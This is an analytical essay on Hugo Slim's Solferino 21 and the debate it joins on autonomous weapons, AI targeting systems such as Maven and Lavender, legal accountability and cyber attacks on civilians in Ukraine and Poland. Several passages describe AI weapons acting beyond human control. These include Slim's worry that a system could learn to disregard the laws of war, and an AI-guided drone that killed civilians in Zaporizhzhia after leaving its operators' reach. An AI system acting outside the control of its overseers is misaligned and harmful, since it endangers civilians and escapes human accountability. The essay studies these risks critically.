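# Hugo Slim on AI, autonomous weapons and digital war in Solferino 21

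## Who Hugo Slim is and what Solferino 21 argues

Hugo Slim is a British scholar of the ethics of war and humanitarian aid at the University of Oxford. Between 2015 and 2020 he ran policy and diplomacy at the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that helps people caught in armed conflict and presses governments and armed groups to follow the laws of war. In his book *Solferino 21: Warfare, Civilians and Humanitarians in the Twenty-First Century*, published in January 2022, Slim argues that war is moving from an industrial age into a computerised one, in which software and artificial intelligence (AI) do more of the fighting, and that the law and the aid agencies will have to change as well.

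### Slim's career

Slim worked in humanitarian relief before he turned to military technology. He studied theology at Oxford, spent five years with Save the Children and then worked for the United Nations, according to *Hugo Slim*, a profile from the Oxford Institute for Ethics, Law and Armed Conflict (ELAC). From 1994 to 2003 he helped lead a master's course in humanitarian practice at Oxford Brookes University, and until 2007 he was chief scholar at the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue in Geneva. He led research on humanitarian ethics at ELAC from 2012 to 2015, when he joined the ICRC. According to Blackfriars Hall's *Dr Hugo Slim*, he did aid work in Morocco, Sudan, Ethiopia and the Palestinian Territories. He now directs the Las Casas Institute for Social Justice at Blackfriars Hall, Oxford, and is still a senior research fellow at ELAC.

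Slim writes about AI as an ethicist who spent five years among people whose job was to study armies, armed groups and their weapons. His career has not included technical work. Duncan Green, a development specialist at the London School of Economics who reviewed the book, suspects that family history also plays a part. Slim's father commanded the SAS, the British special forces regiment, and his grandfather led the British campaign in Burma in the Second World War.

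### Solferino and the laws of war

The title of *Solferino 21* refers to the 1859 battle of Solferino in northern Italy, where a French and Sardinian alliance defeated the Austrian Empire. *Updating the Red Cross model* (Csortea, 2022) describes how Henri Dunant, a Swiss businessman travelling to meet clients, found himself among tens of thousands of wounded soldiers left to die. His 1862 account, *A Memory of Solferino*, inspired the founding of the Red Cross movement and the First Geneva Convention of 1864, in which states agreed to protect the wounded in war. Dunant's company went bankrupt, and the scandal soon drove him out of the ICRC and Geneva, according to the historian Boyd van Dijk's May 2022 review of Slim's book in Just Security, also titled *A Memory of Solferino*. Dunant later received the first Nobel Peace Prize.

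States have added to the 1864 convention many times. The result is international humanitarian law (IHL), or the laws of war, which limits how parties may fight and protects people who are not fighting. Three of its rules matter most for new weapons. Distinction requires parties to attack only military targets. Proportionality forbids attacks whose expected harm to civilians is excessive relative to the military gain. Precaution requires commanders to take feasible steps to spare civilians.

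In *Conflict, Rights and the Machine*, a speech for the ICRC in New Delhi, Slim (2018) applied these rules to autonomous weapon systems. Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention; the ICRC calls selecting and attacking their "critical functions". Such weapons existed well before the current wave of AI. According to The Hoya, Georgetown University's student newspaper, the Israeli Harpy, for example, crashes into the source of an enemy radar signal without a direct human command. Slim's legal starting point was Article 36 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, under which any new weapon must be capable of complying with IHL. He added that the law addresses human beings, not machines, so people have to stay in control.

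### How the book came about

Slim developed his ideas in public talks while he was at the ICRC. In New Delhi in January 2018 he spoke only about autonomous weapons, and counted 90 states with military drones, at least 28 with armed drones and at least nine that had used them. The Strategist's *New wars, new weapons* (2019) reported his May 2019 lecture at the Australian National University, where he discussed new weapons alongside the growing contest between great powers and asked whether AI would remain a weapon or become a "non-human combatant". That July, the Malaysian Institute of Defence and Security (MiDAS, 2019) hosted him for a talk on AI and cyberwarfare. At Georgetown in February 2020 he asked how anyone could put a red cross on a hospital in cyberspace.

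He announced the book during the same visit. He said in Georgetown Journal of International Affairs' *Dr. Hugo Slim on the Changing Landscape of Humanitarian Action* that the modern battlefield had changed from a field into a series of battle spaces, and that he wanted to describe them all and then the humanitarian response. The six he named were outer space, cyberspace, climate space, urban space, social space and geopolitical space.

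ELAC's *Solferino 21*, the home page of the research project behind the book, lists the ICRC and the national Red Cross societies of Germany, Norway and Great Britain as funders, and the 160th anniversary of Dunant's text as the occasion. Although Slim had recently been an ICRC official and had Red Cross funding, Van Dijk thought the book was critical of the Red Cross, and was struck that Slim questioned neutrality, the ICRC's best-known principle.

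The book has three parts, on warfare, civilians and the humanitarian system. According to page references given by the legal scholar Kai Ambos in Verfassungsblog's *Humanizing Warfare as a Project of Power Politics and Colonial Exclusion* (2023), the part on warfare takes up about 94 of some 246 pages. Its discussion of AI in computerised war is short. It begins on page 67, and by page 85 the book moves on to climate and other global trends. Ambos nevertheless judges that "next-generation warfare" as a whole is Slim's main concern.

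### Computerised warfare

Slim bases the thesis on a parallel between Solferino and today. In a line Ambos quotes, he writes that the battle came at a "pivotal moment" in the technology of war, and he thinks the present is another. Industrial warfare was beginning in 1859. Armies are now moving from industrial to computerised warfare, Slim's name for war fought through networked, partly automated and AI-based systems.

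To show what is changing, Slim lists ten characteristics of this century's wars. The explanations here come from ELAC's *Warfare today and tomorrow*, on the project's website, though Ambos finds the same ten in the book. The wars have been militarily small, with no battle on the scale of Solferino. Even at Mosul, one of the largest battles, an Iraqi force of 94,000 fought 12,000 Islamic State fighters. Most of the wars have been civil wars in Muslim-majority countries, with foreign backers and many armed groups on each side. They have been long and increasingly urban. There is also much chronic political violence that lawyers do not classify as war, and much "sub-threshold" action, such as sabotage, cybercrime and election tampering, which states can deny. The wars are "hyperlegal", meaning that they involve many rules and lawyers, and the public takes part in them through phones and social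 media. The remaining characteristic is computerised warfare, which ELAC describes as the only one without precedent.

Digital war is new, on this account, because of how its parts work together. Surveillance systems gather very large amounts of detailed information. AI software sorts it and recommends tactics to a commander in real time. Drones then attack, defend, watch or carry supplies, alone, in swarms or beside human soldiers. Together they operate with a speed and precision beyond the individual operator's understanding, which Slim sees as a challenge to human autonomy. ELAC overstates the point when it writes that most fighting machines today are such "systems of systems" rather than mechanical platforms like tanks and artillery. It gives no figures to support this, and a modern tank is surely both a mechanical platform and a system of systems.

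Slim's claim that only one item on the list is new also needs some care. ELAC describes two other items in much the same terms, writing that there are more laws of war than ever before and that people communicate war "as never before". The claim holds up better if it means a new kind of thing rather than more of something old. Dunant's contemporaries had laws of war and propaganda, and picnic parties watched battles from nearby hills, but nobody in 1859 had a machine that could choose whom to attack. Even so, the list counts computers twice, because the public joins in today's wars through them.

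### Three new domains

Armies have long fought on land, at sea and in the air. According to ELAC, great powers are preparing to expand into three more domains.

Outer space is already the "back office" of war on the ground, in ELAC's phrase, and states may also fight there as they compete for advantage over the whole planet.

Cyberspace is the inside of computer programs and networks, where one side's specialists spy on or attack the other's systems and defend their own. ELAC distinguishes this from AI-based weapons and surveillance, which act on people in physical space. A drone that steers by AI is therefore part of computerised warfare but not cyber warfare. Cyber attacks matter to Slim mainly because they can reach the whole of a society that runs its infrastructure, money and health care on networks, more fully than bombers ever could.

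The third, "personal space", is the least familiar and was not among the six battle spaces of 2020. It covers the bodies and private lives of individuals. Soldiers may acquire augmented-reality headsets, digital implants, exoskeletons and drugs that raise stamina or dull fear. War reaches civilians, who live partly online, through their phones and laptops as surveillance, disinformation or the loss of access to a bank account. The category is untidy, since an attack on somebody's phone is also an attack in cyberspace, but it adds a focus on the person affected. Slim then turns to "digital civilians", a term from the publisher's synopsis, as reproduced in Readings' *Solferino 21*.

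### The forecast of big war

Slim forecasts both new technology and the return of "big war", a clash between the huge armed forces of great powers, unlike the small and lopsided wars of 2000 to 2020. He expects such a war to spread across all six domains.

The book was released on 27 January 2022 and had its launch panel on 22 February, according to the Changing Character of War Centre's *Book Launch*. Two days after the panel, Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine. Slim had already talked about the long-range risk of global conflict in his Australian lecture of May 2019. In *Ukraine, Intervention, and the Post-Liberal Order*, a 2022 review essay, the political theorist James Pattison called Slim's warning somewhat prescient. He noted that Slim had picked out Russia's new security strategy, with its resolve to defend Russian "cultural values" against Westernisation.

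How much credit Slim deserves depends on what counts as a big war. He was right that the run of militarily small wars would not last, and the invasion ended it. But Ukraine is not a great power, and Western states have sent it weapons instead of armies. Pattison wrote that the conflict had "at times threatened to become" a big war, which implies that it was not one yet. Slim seems to have agreed. In July 2022, more than four months into the invasion, CHA (2022), the host of a German podcast on humanitarian action, quoted him as saying that great powers were preparing for "a massive war", different from the wars in which most aid workers were then working. The American and Israeli war with Iran was in progress in March 2026, when Camosy (2026) discussed the ethics of AI weapons in *Just war theory in the age of AI weapons*. That war also set states against each other without a direct clash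 between great powers.

Slim gave no probability for the risk, so it is hard to say what would prove him wrong. The project's horizon was about ten years, so the strong version of the forecast remains open until roughly 2032.

### What reviewers made of it

Reviewers liked the book but disagreed about which part was best. Green found it "superb (if a bit uneven)". He liked the first part, on warfare, most and called Slim's account of next-generation war "seriously scary". He thought the part on civilians was the weakest, because Slim divides the world into civilians and aid agencies and says little about politics, public authority, faith organisations, diasporas or violence by civilians themselves. Pattison, by contrast, found the civilians part the most enlightening, because Slim shows how much people in war do to protect and help one another. He thought the moral problems of AI and space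 war would be familiar to many readers of his journal, *Ethics & International Affairs*. He was least persuaded by the proposals for a simpler, more local aid system.

The two verdicts are more compatible than they seem, because Slim's pages on AI bring together a debate that specialists already knew and so offer more to newcomers. Green also had a working relationship with Slim, and finished the book on his way to Nairobi, where they were to run a workshop together. Hurst's *Solferino 21* (2024), the publisher's page for the paperback, quotes a reviewer in a third journal, *Medicine, Conflict and Survival*, who recommends the book to anyone interested in humanitarian relief. Publishers choose which praise to quote, so this is weak evidence of the book's quality.

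Van Dijk's criticism bears more directly on the thesis. He admired the book but thought it "highly unlikely" that Solferino was a tipping point in European history, and doubted that Dunant founded modern humanitarianism. If van Dijk is right, the parallel between 1859 and today is more a literary device than evidence. That would weaken the suggestion that war moves from one age to the next at identifiable moments, and that the present is one of them. It would not affect the argument about computers, because whether AI changes war does not depend on what happened in Lombardy.

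Ambos was surprised by Slim's statement that war in this century has "not yet been as horrendous in scale and intensity" as in the last, and cited Afghanistan, Syria, Yemen, Tigray and Ukraine against it. The statement is hard to fault as a comparison with a century of two world wars, and by saying "not yet" Slim warns that this could change. Ambos had a stronger complaint about the law, that Slim doesn't fully acknowledge how little the 1949 Geneva Convention on civilians protected them.

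Slim has since "shifted from war to climate", as he told the podcast Trumanitarian in early 2024, and his next book, *Humanitarianism 2.0*, appeared that year. In a March 2026 interview, GPPi's *Hugo Slim on the Need for Ecological Humanitarianism*, he argued that aid agencies should save people and nature together, and did not mention AI or weapons. His account of computerised war therefore predates most of the fighting in Ukraine, including the strike of 6 July 2026, when a Russian drone flying on AI guidance, beyond its operators' control, killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. In *Faster, not wiser*, Luke Moffett (2026) calls the strike the first reported use of lethal autonomous weapons against civilians, although the drone was searching for fuel canisters.

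## Autonomous weapons and the limits of human control

Slim begins his argument about autonomous weapons with the example of a sword. He developed the argument most fully in a November 2019 article for the Malaysian broadcaster Astro Awani. A sword has no mind and makes no decisions. It lies on the grass while its owner rests and becomes a weapon only when somebody picks it up. Slim infers that a weapon, as people have traditionally understood the word, works only under human control. If a sword suddenly began to fight on its own, he writes, it would be a "non-human combatant".

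Slim then imagines an AI system that an army launches to loiter, patrol or look for the enemy. Programmers have set some limits, but the system learns in use, picks its own targets and decides when to attack. He asks when it stops being a weapon and becomes a combatant, but leaves the question open. In his Australian lecture six months earlier, according to The Strategist, he had wondered whether such a machine might acquire "ethical expertise and responsibility of its own".

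### Two lists of problems

In his 2019 article, Slim names autonomy, judgement and speed as problems with these machines. ELAC's pages for the book project list judgement, responsibility and "human authenticity". These five problems form a sequence.

Autonomous weapons raise problems of autonomy and judgement, because a machine selects targets by itself and may select badly. Slim feared in 2019 that a machine programmed to respect the laws of war might learn to disregard them, while ELAC asks how anyone can be sure of programming those laws into it at all. The machine also works faster than people can think, so they don't have time to correct its mistakes. If it kills the wrong people, somebody has to answer for it. ELAC suggests this could be the military, the manufacturer or the machine itself, or that humans and machines could share a "hybrid liability".

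The worry about human authenticity would remain even if autonomous weapons never made a mistake. ELAC asks whether war and suffering will lose some of their significance once humans no longer kill directly.

### Mines, traps and ships' guns

The landmine is an obvious counterexample to Slim's definition of a weapon, which is modelled on the sword. It kills without anyone wielding it, and armies have used it for generations. Slim answers that mines, like carefully covered holes, are "really traps" that people set. This preserves his definition, but lawyers and generals both count mines as weapons. And if a device that acts alone can be a trap instead of a combatant, an army could call its loitering drones traps too.

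Crootof (2018), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and the Limits of Analogy*, makes a better distinction, based on whether the weapon itself selects a target. An autonomous weapon does this by drawing conclusions from information it has gathered, whereas a mine or a tripwire gun responds predictably to a preset trigger. Most drones and "fire and forget" missiles of the time fell in between, because a person still had to choose the target or approve the attack.

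Selecting its own targets is not enough to make a weapon a combatant. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) points out that the usual definition of an autonomous weapon covers the close-in guns that most navies have used for decades to shoot down missiles. Nobody considers those guns combatants. Slim's case therefore has to rest on the other feature of his imagined system, its ability to learn in the field.

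Slim has a point here, since Crootof also thought it unclear how existing law applied to weapons that learn after deployment. But engineers have made the improvements to the best-documented military AI. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), a report for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, describes how the US Army developed the Maven Smart System, software that helps soldiers find and choose targets. When changing weather made an algorithm less accurate, soldiers noticed and worked with the developers to improve it.

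### What the label changes in law

The standard legal reply to Slim is that international humanitarian law binds people, so a machine remains a means of warfare however intelligently it behaves. Slim had made the same point in New Delhi in 2018. It is in tension with his later use of the term "non-human combatant", because combatants have duties under the law. The two positions can be reconciled if the term is read as a warning. A machine that fought like a soldier but could not have a soldier's duties would be fighting outside the law, which is a reason to keep people in control of it.

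Crootof shows that classing an autonomous weapon as a weapon or as a combatant has practical effects. A weapon is legal if it can be used lawfully, but a combatant must be able to tell soldiers from civilians. In 2018 Crootof thought that autonomous weapons could meet the first standard but not the second, so deploying the same machine was lawful if it was classed as a weapon and unlawful if it was classed as a combatant.

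Both sides of the debate treat autonomous systems as weapons or as soldiers, depending on which suits their argument. Supporters of a ban describe killer robots that cannot show mercy, then cite earlier bans on weapons as precedents. Their opponents describe precise weapons, then praise them as soldiers who never get tired or seek revenge. Crootof rejects both comparisons and concludes that states need new law. Child soldiers and animals also act unpredictably and cannot be guilty of war crimes, but the law on them offers little help. An autonomous system may also be malware or a network of sensors and robots, with no single body to compare to a soldier or to Slim's sword.

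*War Torts* explains that if no person acts wilfully, nobody is directly criminally liable for an autonomous weapon's mistake, whether the machine counts as a weapon or as a soldier gone rogue. Filler, in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, denies that AI creates any accountability gap of its own. Rifles and cruise missiles never had intentions either, and the law requires commanders to foresee what their weapons will do. A naval captain who is asleep when her ship negligently collides with another still loses her command. Filler argues that it is wrong to use a system if the commander cannot predict how it will behave.

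The two positions are compatible. A navy can dismiss a captain without proving intent, but a war crimes court generally cannot convict without that proof. Commanders can therefore be responsible for an autonomous weapon and still escape punishment for what it does. ELAC's "hybrid liability" would probably make this worse, because assigning part of the blame to the machine reduces the blame that people carry.

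### Agents and "functional moral autonomy"

ELAC borrows the word "warbot" from Kenneth Payne, a scholar of strategy at King's College London. It also quotes his contrast between earlier weapons and AI in *I, Warbot* (2021): "they were tools, whereas AI is an agent." According to a review in the Morning Star, Payne counts both the hand axe and the thermonuclear warhead as tools, despite their difference in power, while AI responds flexibly and autonomously to changing conditions.

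Payne's idea of an AI agent is more modest than Slim's idea of an AI combatant. In an interview with the Carnegie Council (2021), Payne called it revolutionary that "non-human minds" might decide to kill, but thought that machines with motives of their own were a very long way off. He expected AI to take over tactical decisions first and possibly the running of a campaign. Strategy would stay with people because it depends on judging such things as what the enemy intends and how hard they will fight. Payne thought there had to be a "firebreak" somewhere in between, where humans step in, but admitted that nobody knew exactly where. An agent in this sense can act flexibly, as a guard dog can, without being legally responsible for its actions.

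ELAC goes further than Payne, writing that AI weapons may be achieving "functional moral autonomy", meaning that they "make ethically-based decisions on their own". It puts the phrase in quotation marks but names no source. The closest precedent is probably a scheme that Allen, Smit and Wallach published in 2005 and that *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) summarises. In that scheme, a machine has operational morality if its programmers build the ethics in, functional morality if it develops the ethics itself, and full morality only if it also has full intelligence and sentience. *Black Box Deployed* (2025) uses the similar term "functional autonomy" for the practical ability to carry out complex moral tasks without constant oversight, and explicitly does not claim that such a machine has free will.

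On this reading, a drone that learned to break off attacks near hospitals would have some functional moral autonomy, whatever was going on inside it. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) likewise treats moral agency in machines as a matter of degree.

*The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blog of the APA, 2022) takes the opposite view, that such weapons "are not morally autonomous in any sense". Moral autonomy requires the ability to choose the principles and goals one lives by. A machine without it can malfunction but cannot commit a war crime. Much of this disagreement is about what "autonomous" means, and the stricter usage is safer when discussing blame. ELAC also makes a factual claim, that weapons may already be reaching this stage, but gives no example of one that has.

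### The damaged warbot

In his review, Green quotes an imaginary example from the book. Enemy fire damages a largely autonomous warbot so badly that it is about to crash, and it must choose between hitting a school and a crowded supermarket.

This is a version of the trolley problem, in which somebody must choose who dies. The rule of distinction does not help, because both buildings are civilian and the warbot is not attacking either. A human pilot in a failing aircraft would face the same choice and might do no better. But the pilot would decide in the cockpit, whereas the warbot's designers must either set a rule in advance or leave the choice to the machine's training. A simple rule, such as steering towards the building with fewer people in it, would settle many cases, provided the machine had data showing that the school was empty on a Sunday.

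The example illustrates the moral dilemma vividly, but ordinary recognition errors are likely to kill far more people than decisions made in such dilemmas. The Russian drone that struck Zaporizhzhia, for example, was searching for fuel canisters.

### Rules and restraint

Slim conceded in New Delhi that people have broken the laws of war as often as they have respected them, and that machines "may even make us humans better" at respecting them in some cases. Heller (2023) develops this argument in full. Soldiers are frightened and angry, and they also make ordinary errors of reasoning, such as being overconfident and seeing what they expect to see. Training does little to correct these errors. For compliance with the law, Heller writes, "humans are the problem, not the solution". Heller also objects that people who oppose autonomous weapons on principle would have to ban them even if the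 weapons killed fewer civilians.

David Omand, a former director of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, now holds a similar view. In 2014 a commission he chaired concluded that nobody could programme autonomous weapons to fight on land within the Geneva Conventions. In *Drone warfare with a moral code*, published in Engelsberg Ideas in June 2026, he writes that advances in AI have changed his mind. He suggests that commanders could assign weights to military gain, expected civilian deaths and confidence in the intelligence, and train a system to balance them. The system would log its reasoning, which a soldier deciding in three seconds under fire cannot do, and the commander who set the weights would be accountable for the result. Omand does not think this would make the machine a moral agent.

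Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, reply that Heller compares real soldiers with ideal machines. Heller's evidence includes a company's figure of 94.78 per cent accuracy in recognising objects, and a promotional video for a scanner that finds concealed weapons in places like shopping malls. Neither reflects battlefield conditions, where people hide and smoke blocks the view. Even if that accuracy held in battle, a machine would misclassify about 52 of every 1,000 objects.

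They also argue that automation weakens restraint in the people who remain. Approving targets becomes mechanical, and soldiers stop treating each approval as a decision to kill. Filler adds that moral judgement needs practice and may decline if checklists and prompts replace it. Slim had made the case for restraint with a story from the Bhagavad Gita, in which the warrior Arjuna recognises fathers, brothers and teachers in the opposing army and drops his bow. Slim asked how anyone could rely on a machine to pause like that. Arjuna does go on to fight, though, so a human who pauses may still decide to kill.

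Heller is right that being non-human is a poor reason to reject a weapon that saves lives. Whether it does save lives is a question of evidence, and on that question Schwarz and Renic have the stronger argument. Omand's weights have a similar problem because they help only if the machine has its facts right, and a perfect log of its decision does not prevent it from bombing the wrong house.

The evidence on human authenticity is also mixed. Critics have long said that remote warfare numbs the people who wage it, but Filler cites research in which drone operators who watched their targets for long periods felt close to them and suffered moral injury, the lasting distress of having taken part in something they believed was wrong. Distance alone evidently does not make killing feel trivial. ELAC's worry has more force with fully autonomous weapons, because there may be nobody watching the target.

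### A thousand decisions an hour

Slim's third problem, speed, arises even when the machine is not a combatant. He asked whether a person still nominally in control could keep pace with an AI system. According to one widely repeated figure, the US Army reportedly wants 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds, which suggests that a person could not.

The figure goes back to Probasco's August 2024 report, which says Army leaders hoped firing units could make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, including decisions to dismiss targets as well as choose them. Later accounts describe it differently. In Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*, published the same month, the goal is to help "a commander" process the decisions. Schwarz, in *Britain’s plan for defence AI risks the ethical and legal integrity*, writes in 2025 that Maven could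 let small teams make up to that many decisions. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* presents the figure as a capability of the software, which it says nominates up to 1,000 targets an hour for strikes.

The figure of 3.6 seconds also depends on one person making every decision. Probasco does not say how many people would share the work, but she reports that in exercises a targeting team of roughly 20 matched the performance of the best American targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff. If 20 people divided 1,000 decisions an hour equally, each would make 50 and have 72 seconds per decision. If each target needed review by three of them, that time would fall to 24 seconds.

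Schwarz and Renic cite a less dramatic but more troubling rate from press reporting on Maven. A person may approve as many as 80 targets in an hour, or one every 45 seconds, in a "rapid staccato" of acceptances. That is enough time to notice that a supposed tank is a bus, but hardly enough to find out who lives in a building.

Speed can also push people into acting early. Payne described a RAND war game in which American and Chinese sides had to imagine that both had strategic-level autonomous systems. As Payne remembered it, players escalated quickly because each side assumed that the other had left more to its machines. This is weak evidence at most, because it comes from a single tabletop exercise that used no computers.

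### Iran, Gaza and Ukraine

By 2026 armies had used AI targeting in several wars, and the clearest figures come from the Iran war. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times what had been possible before. That averages about 42 an hour across the whole force, far below the 1,000 decisions an hour in the army's vision, though a strike involves much more than a decision. CSET cites an 11 March update in which Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander, put the total at 5,500 targets.

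Maven works much like the "recommender systems" Slim describes. Computer vision marks possible targets in satellite or drone footage with a yellow box. A user selects one, the software ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could hit it, and the user orders the strike. Cooper insisted that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". CSIS believes that the speed need not impair judgement, but its evidence is about productivity and includes no error rate or count of civilian deaths. The U.S. Army article *Army's Combined Arms Command to integrate Maven C2 smart system into training* describes plans for an eight-hour operators' course.

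Leaving the decision to a human is also a policy, which can change. CSIS reports that in 2026 Anthropic, the AI company whose model Claude runs inside Maven, refused to drop contract terms restricting Claude's use in fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon responded by labelling the company a supply chain risk.

Human review seems to have been less thorough in Gaza. The journalist Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine in April 2024 that an Israeli program called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. Intelligence officers told Abraham that they often spent about 20 seconds on a name before approving a strike. The Israeli army denied that it used AI to identify militants and said its systems only assisted analysts. If the officers are right, a person formally approved each strike but exercised very little control.

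These are decision-support systems, which make recommendations while a commander formally decides. They fit Slim's category of recommender systems far better than his warbots. ELAC mentions the recommenders in a single sentence and then builds its ethical discussion around the warbots. That emphasis looks misplaced, because a person who approves a list also faces problems of judgement, speed and responsibility. As Schwarz writes, AI is "more than an instrument", because it becomes part of how people and machines think together. McCauley (2026), in *Promise or peril?*, argues that such tools could change the norms and thresholds of war.

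The weapons used in Ukraine come closer to the warbot. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* notes the broad use there of "increasingly autonomous" systems, a phrase that can describe many kinds of weapon. Enemark told a British parliamentary committee in *Written Evidence (AIW0004)* that a weapon containing AI is not usually an autonomous weapon, since AI may perform only one of its functions, such as steering. Omand writes that Russia and China have both fielded weapons that can kill without a human decision. The Zaporizhzhia drone, once out of its operators' reach, is the nearest known case to Slim's sword that fights by itself, though people had chosen to launch it.

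## Cyber attack, information warfare and the risks to civilians

Slim expected autonomy, judgement and speed to cause trouble in cyber warfare as well as on the physical battlefield. Attackers insert malicious software into enemy computers to pause them, repurpose them or destroy their core functions. In his 2019 article for Astro Awani, he named three further dangers specific to cyber warfare.

The largest-scale risk to civilians arises because essential services depend on computers. This gives a society a very broad "attack surface", meaning all the points at which a hostile digital operation can reach it. Slim feared that one pinpoint attack could "switch off" a whole society in seconds, which he called "maximum effect from minimal strike".

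Individuals also have an attack surface, since large computer systems can gather data on millions of people and watch them all at once. Slim thought AI might then decide whom to detain, conscript or deport. If the Israeli officers who described Lavender are right, the program did something close to what he forecast, although it picked out people to kill.

Slim's remaining worry was that cyber attackers can stay anonymous. Victims often don't know who attacked them, and those who do may keep quiet because an accusation could reveal their own access to the enemy's networks. An attacker who is never named has less to fear from courts, retaliation or public shame.

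### Precision and the law

Slim also saw some advantages in cyber weapons. In his February 2020 interview with the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, he said any cyber attack in an armed conflict can and should comply with IHL. He said wiping out a whole city's electricity would be indiscriminate and disproportionate, but cyber attacks may sometimes comply with the law better than attacks with other weapons, because they can be more precise. He wanted rules of attribution under which an attacker would declare "this was an attack by me". Without them, he said, commanders' responsibilities could "evaporate".

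The ICRC's *International Humanitarian Law and the Challenges of Contemporary Armed Conflicts*, published in 2019 while Slim was head of policy, gives technical grounds for his optimism about precision. Malicious software usually spreads by itself only if somebody designs it to, and hitting a specific target may require a custom-made tool. The need for custom tools is also a reason to doubt his fear that a whole society could be switched off at once, since a tool built for one power company's controls may be useless against another's. The ICRC noted that cyber operations had not yet caused major human harm. It was concerned about hospitals, which have many networked devices, and about overreaction, because a state that finds an intruder in its systems may be unable to tell spying from preparation for an attack and may assume the worst.

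States have also not agreed on what the law forbids. Sari (2025), in *War and Law in a Digital World*, discusses a Ukrainian operation reported in December 2023, in which military intelligence destroyed databases on the servers of Russia's tax service. The rule of distinction protects civilian "objects", and lawyers disagree about whether data is an object. Even if it is, the rules on attacks cover only acts of violence, and deleting a file does no physical damage. The ICRC's view is that replacing paper files with digital ones should not reduce their protection. That is surely right, because a pensioner whose records have been deleted is as badly off as one whose records were burned. Slim says that cyber attacks must respect the Geneva Conventions, but until states accept the ICRC's view, it remains unclear what that requires.

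### Has a cyber attack switched off a society?

The war in Ukraine has tested Slim's fear more severely than any other conflict. On the first day of the invasion, hackers disabled modems on a satellite network owned by the American company Viasat. Viasat's *KA-SAT Network cyber attack overview* (2022) reports that most users were unaffected, but that the attack hit several thousand customers in Ukraine and tens of thousands elsewhere in Europe. According to CCDCOE's *Viasat KA-SAT attack (2022)*, Ukraine's armed forces used the network, so the attackers had a plausible military aim, but most of the customers affected were outside Ukraine.

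Hackers have cut off electricity in Ukraine several times. In December 2015 they left about 230,000 customers without power for one to six hours. In *Sandworm Disrupts Power in Ukraine Using a Novel Attack Against Operational Technology*, Proska, Wolfram and colleagues (2023) reconstructed a wartime attack. Sandworm, a hacking unit of Russian military intelligence, had entered the victim's network by June 2022 and then reached the system that controlled its substations. On 10 October it loaded a disc image, a file that the computer treats as a CD, and used the control software's own commands, probably to open circuit breakers. The power went off just as Russia began several days of missile strikes on infrastructure in Ukrainian cities, including the victim's. Proska and colleagues could not establish whether Sandworm had coordinated with the missile crews.

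The attack on Kyivstar, Ukraine's largest telephone operator, came closest to Slim's scenario. It began on 12 December 2023 and cut off some 24 million users for days, according to RFE/RL's *Russian Hackers Were Inside Ukraine Telecoms Giant For Months, Says Cyberespionage Chief*. The hackers wiped thousands of virtual servers and computers, but The Moscow Times (2024) reported that the company had restored service nationwide by 20 December. Ukraine's security service, the SSU, blamed Sandworm and said that the attack significantly affected civilians but did not seriously affect military communications, which use different protocols. The harm therefore fell mainly on civilians, whom the rule of distinction protects. The hackers could also have located individual users' phones and intercepted their text messages, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Russian hackers infiltrated Kyivstar networks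 since at least May 2023*.

None of these attacks shut down Ukraine as a whole. A cyber attack can do its damage in moments, as Slim said, but the "minimal strike" took months of work. *Layered Ambiguity*, a 2026 commentary from the London defence institute RUSI, argues that cyber effects are harder to scale and calibrate than bombing, and that hacking is more useful for reconnaissance and for confusing an enemy at the start of an operation.

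The commentary concerns the American raid on Caracas of 3 January 2026, when US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. President Trump said "a certain expertise" had turned off most of the city's lights. In Axios' *Maduro raid had telltale signs of a cyber-enabled blackout* (2026), former officials and security experts said the outage looked like the work of military hackers. But CyberScoop's *The Caracas operation suggests cyber was part of the plan* describes bullet holes and wrecked equipment at at least three substations, and experts thought this damage alone could explain the outages. A Venezuelan engineer said only a few areas had lost power, some for minutes and others for a couple of hours.

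Governments have come closer to shutting down whole societies than hackers have, mostly by cutting off their own people. Access Now's *When repression meets resistance* counts 313 internet shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, including 125 related to conflict in 14 countries. The total includes blocks on single platforms, so many of the shutdowns were partial. In Myanmar, where the military regime imposed 76 of the shutdowns, an aid worker near Tamu said that people took shelter as soon as the phone signal dropped because they had learned that an air strike would follow. During mass protests in January 2026, Iran's people had been almost entirely offline for more than 90 hours when TechRadar's *Internet censorship hit 'half the world’s population' in 2025, Surfshark warns* (2026) appeared. In his 2019 article, Slim treats cutting people off as something an enemy would have to do by cyber attack,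 so he misses the most common method, in which a government orders network operators to stop service.

### Below the threshold of war

Great powers often prefer hostile acts that fall just short of war, because they can extend their influence without the losses of open fighting. ELAC's examples include Russian subversion of Western elections, Chinese pressure on Hong Kong, and Western support for democratic movements against unfriendly authoritarian governments.

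An attack on Poland in December 2025 shows what such an operation can involve. During a period of snowstorms and low temperatures, hackers struck more than 30 wind and solar farms, a manufacturer and a plant that heats the homes of almost half a million customers, according to the *Energy Sector Incident Report* (2026) by CERT Polska, the national computer emergency team. The hackers damaged control equipment at the wind and solar farms, and the grid operator lost contact with the sites, but the turbines and panels kept producing electricity. At the heating plant, security software blocked a program meant to destroy the plant's data. In August, after an investigation of more than three months, CERT Polska (2026) disclosed that the campaign had also targeted a second heating plant.

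Poland was not at war, and IHL applies only in armed conflict. The rules that Slim relied on in 2020 therefore do not cover the kind of operation that ELAC calls the great powers' "instrument of choice". The ICRC had already noted in 2019 that most recent cyber operations had taken place outside armed conflict, and that several would have been illegal within one. Calling such operations war would make IHL apply, but Johais (2026) points out in *Digital War Participation* that a declaration of war is a political decision, which serves to justify force and draws money away from schools and hospitals.

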